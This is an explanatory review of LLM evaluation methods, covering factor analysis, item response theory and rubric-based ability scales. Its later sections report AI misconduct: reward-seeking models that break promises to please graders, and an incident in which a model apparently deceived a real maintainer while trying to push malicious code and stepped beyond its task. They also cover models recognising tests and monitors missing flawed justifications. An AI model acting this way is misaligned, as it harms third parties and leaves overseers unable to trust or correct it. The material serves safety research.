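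Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the results of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that affected every test. They also found a smaller factor that combined specialized knowledge with reading and writing. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or acquired expertise. In people, a general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in performance on mental tests. For the language models, the figure was 65.6%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns at the University of Oxford.

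More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' results on ten popular benchmarks. This suggests that many of these benchmarks measure much the same thing.

### Why researchers find different numbers of factors

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover. Burnell and colleagues included four language modeling tests, which made up most of their language modeling factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so they could not have found that factor even if their models differed greatly in that ability.

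The choice of models also affects which factors appear. If a sample includes both tiny and huge models, the huge ones will probably do better at nearly everything, and all the scores will correlate. Among models of similar size, other differences are easier to see, such as whether a developer trained mainly on computer code or on conversation. If every model in the sample were equally good at arithmetic, there would be no arithmetic factor even though they could all do it, because factors come from differences between models.

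Researchers' theories also affect how they classify a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues classified HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, as domain knowledge, while Ilić and Gignac classified it as fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues then found that it grouped with comprehension.

So "three factors" and "one general factor" both describe particular tables of scores, not the number of abilities language models have.

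### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. People have nothing comparable, so methods designed for people leave it out. Kearns analyzed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. He combined factor analysis with scaling laws, which predict performance from size. In simplified form, his model has two steps:

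ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

The first step lets size affect each ability, but two models with the same number of parameters can still differ in the part of an ability that size doesn't explain. The second step allows for effects specific to each task, as ordinary factor analysis does.

Kearns also rescaled the scores. On a task with two options, a model that guesses gets about 50%. Going from 85% to 95% usually takes a bigger improvement than going from 65% to 75%. After rescaling, the gain from 85% to 95% is about 1.35 units, and the gain from 65% to 75% is about 0.85.

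Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that was related to size. In Kearns's combined model, no factor dominated. He concluded that the general factor was illusory and that earlier researchers had mistaken size for an ability. But he also ran an analysis that rescaled the scores and left size out:

| Analysis | Share of the largest factor | Share of the second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, without size | 72% | 16% |
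| Rescaled scores, without size | 41% | 37% |
| Rescaled scores, with size | 41% | 36% |

The dominant factor disappeared when he rescaled the scores, and adding size then changed almost nothing. These results show that the number of large factors can depend on how researchers scale the scores, but they don't show that the factor was a stand-in for size.

Another of Kearns's calculations is more informative about model size. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score that size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the tendency for models that do well on one task to do well on others, but much of it remains unexplained. Better training data might explain some of the rest, since it could improve many abilities at once without adding parameters.

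The main evidence for including size is that it improved two measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. Kearns also tested whether the abilities he estimated could predict scores on a task he had left out. The average error of these predictions was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

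Kearns interpreted his three main factors as abilities that emerge at different model sizes. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers reasoning and sarcasm, and the third, which appears mostly in the largest models, covers keeping track of several steps. But the factors may only reflect task difficulty. Tasks of similar difficulty can form a factor simply because the same models are beginning to solve them, and that would also make factors appear one after another as models grow.

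### Giving each question a difficulty

Item response theory works with single questions instead of total scores. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance of a correct answer:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The number a, called discrimination, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a is 1.5, a model with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance on one of difficulty 2.

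This model would average 82% on a benchmark with only the easier questions, 18% on one with only the harder questions, and 50% on an equal mix, but its ability is 1 in all three cases. Researchers can therefore use ability, but not average scores, to compare models that answered different questions, as long as they have placed all the questions on the same scale.

The formula can also help identify bad questions. If *a* is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the question is a poor measure of ability. If *a* is negative, better models do worse, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. Federiakin recommends removing such questions from leaderboards.

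He also argues that correct answers to harder questions should count for more. The two-parameter formula doesn't quite do that. When all the models answer the same questions, the weight of a correct answer depends on the question's a, not its difficulty. If a is the same for every question, two models with 60 correct answers each get the same ability estimate, even if one of them solved the hardest questions and missed the easy ones. That pattern might be a sign of memorization, but it doesn't show up in the ability estimate, so a researcher has to check separately how well the formula fits each model's answers.

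Multiple-choice tests need a further term for guessing. With four options, even a very weak model gets about 25% right, so adding the term raises the 18% chance in the example to 39%.

The basic formula assumes that only one ability matters, that each question is equally difficult for models of equal ability, and that a model's success on one question doesn't affect its success on the next. Contamination breaks the second assumption, because a question is much easier for a model that saw the answer in training. Researchers also need answers from many models to estimate a question's difficulty, so they can't place a new question on the scale until those models have answered it.

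### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, get around this by rating each question before any model answers it. They wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, and based the general abilities on a list of 14 that Hernández-Orallo, one of the co-authors, had helped to draw up in 2019:

| Group | What the rubrics rate |
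|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday knowledge, natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences, social sciences and humanities |
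| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is, and how much work it contains |

The last two rubrics help separate ability from other causes of success and failure. A very familiar question may be easy because the model has memorized it. Ten simple sums counted as one question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, but they don't require better arithmetic. An additional rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

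Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or more and gives three example questions per level. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated samples of the questions, then discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's average agreement with their consensus was 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. All five had worked on the project, so outside raters might agree less.

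The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Zhou and colleagues haven't yet tested this on people, and one of their examples doesn't fit. They suggest the Sally-Anne false-belief task may be at level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds pass it. Until someone calibrates the scales, a 4 in social understanding and a 4 in logic may not be equally demanding.

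#### What the benchmarks measured

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to profile each benchmark. They expected a good test of logical reasoning, for example, to vary widely in how much logic its questions required while requiring little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks met this standard for the abilities it claimed to measure. One set of civil service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning, but the questions varied more in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required than in how much logic they required.

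*Scales++* (2025) puts the ratings to a more practical use, choosing smaller sets of benchmark questions so that testing costs less.

#### From questions to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, they measured how often it succeeded on questions at each level of that scale. They left out any question that demanded a higher level of something else, because a model might fail a chemistry question because of the mathematics in it. They fitted a curve to the results and took the model's ability to be roughly the level at which it had a 50% chance of success.

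For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this gave an ability of 4.3. The model got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would have lowered its average to below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on the other 14 models, whereas adding new models can change the results of factor analysis and item response theory.

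The profiles help to explain results that look contradictory. A small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales, yet its results on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning were very different:

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low demands on reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Higher demands on reasoning |
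| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning demands around level 4, sometimes 5 |

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is more useful than concluding that the model can reason, as the first result alone might suggest, or that it can't, as the last might. Researchers could test the explanation directly by putting the missing facts in the prompt, which should help the model if it fails GPQA questions for lack of knowledge.

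Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, and also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds.

#### How well the ratings predict results

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on a model's earlier results and the question ratings to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. They scored its predictions with AUROC, the chance that the program gave a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher probability of success than one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

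The program scored about 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Its probabilities were fairly accurate, off by four percentage points on average even on the new benchmarks. For comparison, the researchers trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks, and its accuracy dropped much further on new benchmarks. It also took around 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the simple program took about four seconds per model on a laptop chip, once GPT-4o had rated the questions.

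This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that makes questions difficult for models, but weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the program didn't use them. The program learned from each model's results which combinations of ratings went with failure. The ratings could predict those failures well even if nothing inside the model corresponded to "logical reasoning" or "attention".

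The method might also miss the kind of shortcut that psychological experiments look for. Suppose a model follows the label in every story about a mislabeled bag. GPT-4o might give the original story and the version with a transparent bag similar ratings for understanding other minds, and the model's errors on the second would only lower its estimated ability. Someone would still have to compare the two versions to discover that the model was following the label. The rating for unusual questions might give only a hint.

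A more practical problem with testing strong models is that the battery has few good questions at level 5 or above. The newest models in the study date from around the start of 2025, and some of their estimated abilities were already above 5. The researchers got these figures by extending the curves past the hardest questions, giving half the weight in each fit to the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. Today's models are far stronger, so the battery would need harder questions for their profiles to mean much.

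### What this would mean for a medical assistant

A hospital choosing a medical assistant could now use these newer methods to carry out Wang and colleagues' three stages: identify the constructs, measure them and validate the measurements.

To identify the constructs, the hospital could collect questions its doctors ask and rate them with the 18 rubrics, which would be more systematic than choosing a benchmark by its name. MedCalcBench is meant to measure medical calculation, including arithmetic, the knowledge behind the calculations and the ability to extract details about a patient. Zhou and colleagues found that its questions mainly test whether a model can scan the information it receives. GPT-4o got 88% of them right, so a hospital would be wrong to treat that score as a measure of medical knowledge.

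For the second stage, the hospital could compare each assistant's ability profile with the demands of the hospital's own questions. An assistant might have excellent medical knowledge but be poor at recognizing its limits. The hospital might also need new rubrics, since the existing ones cover abilities and knowledge but not tendencies such as giving in to a doctor who insists on a wrong diagnosis.

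The third stage is the least developed. Zhou and colleagues predicted results on new benchmarks, and Kearns predicted results on a task he had left out, but both used test questions with known solutions. The hospital would want to know whether a profile predicts mistakes with real patients, whose records may be incomplete and whose doctors may ask vague questions. It would have to collect that evidence itself, for example by having doctors review a sample of the assistant's answers.

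### Too many relatives, too few models

Large samples of models can be less varied than they look. Of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues used, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and cut them to 591, mostly because so many were close variants of each other. Their results barely changed when they repeated the analysis with larger samples, but developers may still have adapted many of the 591 from the same few originals. Kearns's 4,395 models came from a leaderboard with only 64 distinct architectures, and he didn't remove near-copies. When a sample contains many closely related models, a statistical test that treats each one as a separate case will make the results look more certain than they are.

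Factors also describe differences between models, and may not correspond to mechanisms inside any one model. Suppose that developers who can afford better mathematics data can also afford better history data. Their models will be good at both subjects, and factor analysis will find a single factor behind them. Inside each model, the parts that do arithmetic and the parts that recall dates could still be separate. If a developer then damaged a model's arithmetic, anyone relying on the general factor would wrongly expect its history to suffer too. To learn whether two abilities share a mechanism, researchers have to change one of them in a particular model and see whether the other changes.

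General scales don't need a large sample, but all of these methods depend on questions that models haven't learned. Once a difficult question and its answer enter the training data, its difficulty estimate from item response theory is out of date, and researchers have to redo it with new models. The question's demand ratings can stay the same, because working it out still takes the same reasoning, but a correct answer no longer shows that the model worked it out. With the rubrics, researchers can write a replacement question and rate it the same day, without waiting for a hundred models to attempt it.

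## Does a diagnosis tell developers anything that a score does not?

A diagnosis usually takes more work than a score, so it is worth having only if it changes what developers do. Three studies from 2026 make it possible to compare the two, though none is presented as machine psychology, machine behavior or AI psychometrics.

### A tie that disappeared

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

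This shows a limit of the index, since anyone who used it to choose a model for work like Epoch's would have expected no difference. Grading by hand gives Epoch a score that better reflects the job, but it still measures performance, so a developer who learns that a model got 65% doesn't know what to change.

The errors that Epoch recorded are more informative. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. If a model's only fault were relying on first attempts, a developer could have it write three drafts and choose the best. That won't help much if the model can't pick the best draft, and its preference for its own work suggests that it might not be able to. The developer could test this by having a person choose instead. If the results improved only then, the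 model's judgment would be the problem. Epoch's list of errors is a good starting point for such experiments, but it doesn't identify a cause.

### Whom is the model trying to please?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One model could learn to do what its developers want, while another could learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave alike and get the same score.

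In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked for a way to tell the two tendencies apart. They call the second one "reward-seeking". In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

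#### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI system behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate the behavior.

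Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often they used the compact form:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants it and the leadership doesn't − rate when the leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

If the rates are 70% and 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that served the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The researchers used log-odds instead of percentages for most comparisons so that they could still detect a shift in a habit already close to 0% or 100%.

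Describing a second party's wishes is an important control. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to serve the user.

#### What changed during training

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, covers four checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Besides the grader and the leadership, the documents described users and an invented European law, which served as a control because there is little reason to expect it to influence a model. Testing six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and two directions required training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

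The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the researchers set against the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. There were exceptions, such as coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, where the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

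| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

A developer who tested only the second condition would conclude that the late checkpoint was more honest, since it broke its promise 9% of the time and the early checkpoint 24%. The first condition shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. Of the three studies, this one has the clearest example of a diagnosis that would change a developer's decision, because more training against dishonesty might only teach such a model to recognize when graders are checking for it.

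#### Could something else explain the gap?

Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the growing gap. The late checkpoint mentioned the invented documents more often in its reasoning, so it might just have remembered them better. When the researchers kept only the answers in which a model correctly recalled the parties' wishes, the average gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 task sets, this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison includes few cases. Longer reasoning was a less likely cause, because the gap also grew among answers of similar length.

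The late checkpoint might also have found it easier to believe that a grader would care about code than that a company's leadership would. When the researchers asked both checkpoints how realistic the documents seemed, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every party. The researchers consider this weak evidence because a model's stated opinion of a document may not show how much the document influenced it.

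Alternatively, a model with more programming experience may connect code with graders more readily than with users or executives. A good test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, but the researchers haven't run it. They point to the ten sets of tasks that put the coding into ethical or safety-related situations. But those tasks still measured coding style, so the honesty results answer this objection better.

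They also tested the method on models whose aims they knew, by training three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please either the grader, the leadership or users. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader and this copy favored it less.

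Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points before cheating was learned to 86 points after in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood already had the impression that the first model had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and the checkpoints were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The diagnosis is also incomplete, because the experiment can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval so that developers won't modify it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that focusing narrowly on reward would miss related motivations that are at least as plausible. Those motivations could matter once no grader is present.

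Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers measure the gap throughout training. A sudden rise might indicate that the grader is rewarding something the developers never intended. Nobody has yet shown that a rise works as a warning. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the invented documents might have failed to influence the model.

### Replaying an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated model misconduct that had already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get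 malicious code into a real software project and deceived its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That describes how bad it was, but developers also need to know why it happened. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, which suggests that it attacked because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. If this fairly innocent explanation is right, correcting the mistake should stop the attack.

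Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. During a long task, an AI agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step and added information that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue or asked it about the situation. They varied the strength of the evidence for this one fact by changing the number of additions, up to 16.

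After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Mistaken identity therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks, since better information about the target changed the model's answers without stopping it, while a direct prohibition usually did stop it.

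This is a reason for developers not to rely on a model's answers to questions about right and wrong. Contreras found the same mismatch between self-report and behavior with questionnaires, but the stakes here are much higher. Five of the six other models in the replay also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

#### Is it motivated reasoning?

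Järviniemi and colleagues call their work an alignment investigation, but they use a psychological term to explain what they found. They think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which wanting a certain conclusion distorts how someone weighs the evidence. For example, the model noticed a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human programmer who used such assistants would have the same file.

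The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. All the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on.

The errors could also be one-sided because targets in cybersecurity exercises are usually simulated, and a model that has learned this may read too much into weak signs of simulation. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a task that the model can finish only if the other person is real. A model that reasons toward whatever lets it finish should then make the opposite error and take a simulated person for a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored finishing tasks, but they lacked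 the information about Anthropic's training to check.

The explanation could still affect how developers supervise models. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a bad justification along with the action it justifies. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a separate incident in which Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior for this reason.

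#### The same score for different reasons

To see how common the behavior was, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model attempted the full attack and, when it didn't, the main reason in its written reasoning:

| Model | Attempted the full attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
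| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but the reasons behind the scores suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if doing so were easier. The replay supports this. It began with the attack well under way, and GPT-5.5 often continued it while Opus 5.5 did not.

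The stated reasons were a poor guide to how some other models behaved, though. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly stopped in the new scenarios, with the stated reason that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, yet both often continued the attack in the replay. Developers can use a model's stated reasons to choose the next experiment, but they would be unwise to treat them as findings.

### When a model recognizes the test

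All these findings could be misleading if the models recognized that they were being tested. Writing new questions can prevent contamination, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a model can recognize a test it has never seen. The problem matters more for a test of honesty, which a model may pass just by behaving well until the test ends, than for a mathematics exam, where it still has to solve the problems.

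Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition that bias results in opposite directions. A model may misbehave more than usual if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because then no one would be harmed. It may behave better than usual if it thinks researchers are testing its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended.

The researchers looked for both kinds in the models' reasoning. In the replay, GPT-6 Astra showed so much awareness of the simulation that they excluded its results. They kept its results from the new scenarios, where it stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers, so a model's reasoning may not show everything it can work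 out.

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test caused the drop. The attack rates alone can't settle this, since they would fall in either case.

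AISI's researchers advise taking misconduct seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said this about a real person. When a model suspects a test, its good behavior is harder to draw conclusions from, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

Højmark and colleagues tried to design a test that models would not recognize as one. If a prompt states that the grader rewards something different from what the user wants, a capable model may take this as a sign that it is being tested. The researchers therefore trained the information into the model using invented documents instead of stating it in the prompt. They then searched about 80,000 answers for expressions of doubt about the documents, and found none from the o3 checkpoints and one from a model that had learned to cheat. The search could not detect doubts that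 a model did not write down.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of stating the conflict in the prompt. Models often sided with the grader there too, but the late checkpoint did so no more than the early one, and on many comparisons it did so less. They think these results were distorted because models recognized the test, and they have some evidence, since the late checkpoint reasoned more about being evaluated. But they also distrust the method partly because it didn't show the increase they expected, which by itself doesn't mean the test is bad. The late checkpoint was also less responsive to instructions in general, which could have reduced its gaps for reasons unrelated to graders.

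Højmark and colleagues are unsure that even the training method will work on future models, which may notice that their beliefs were implanted and hide the preferences the experiment is meant to reveal.
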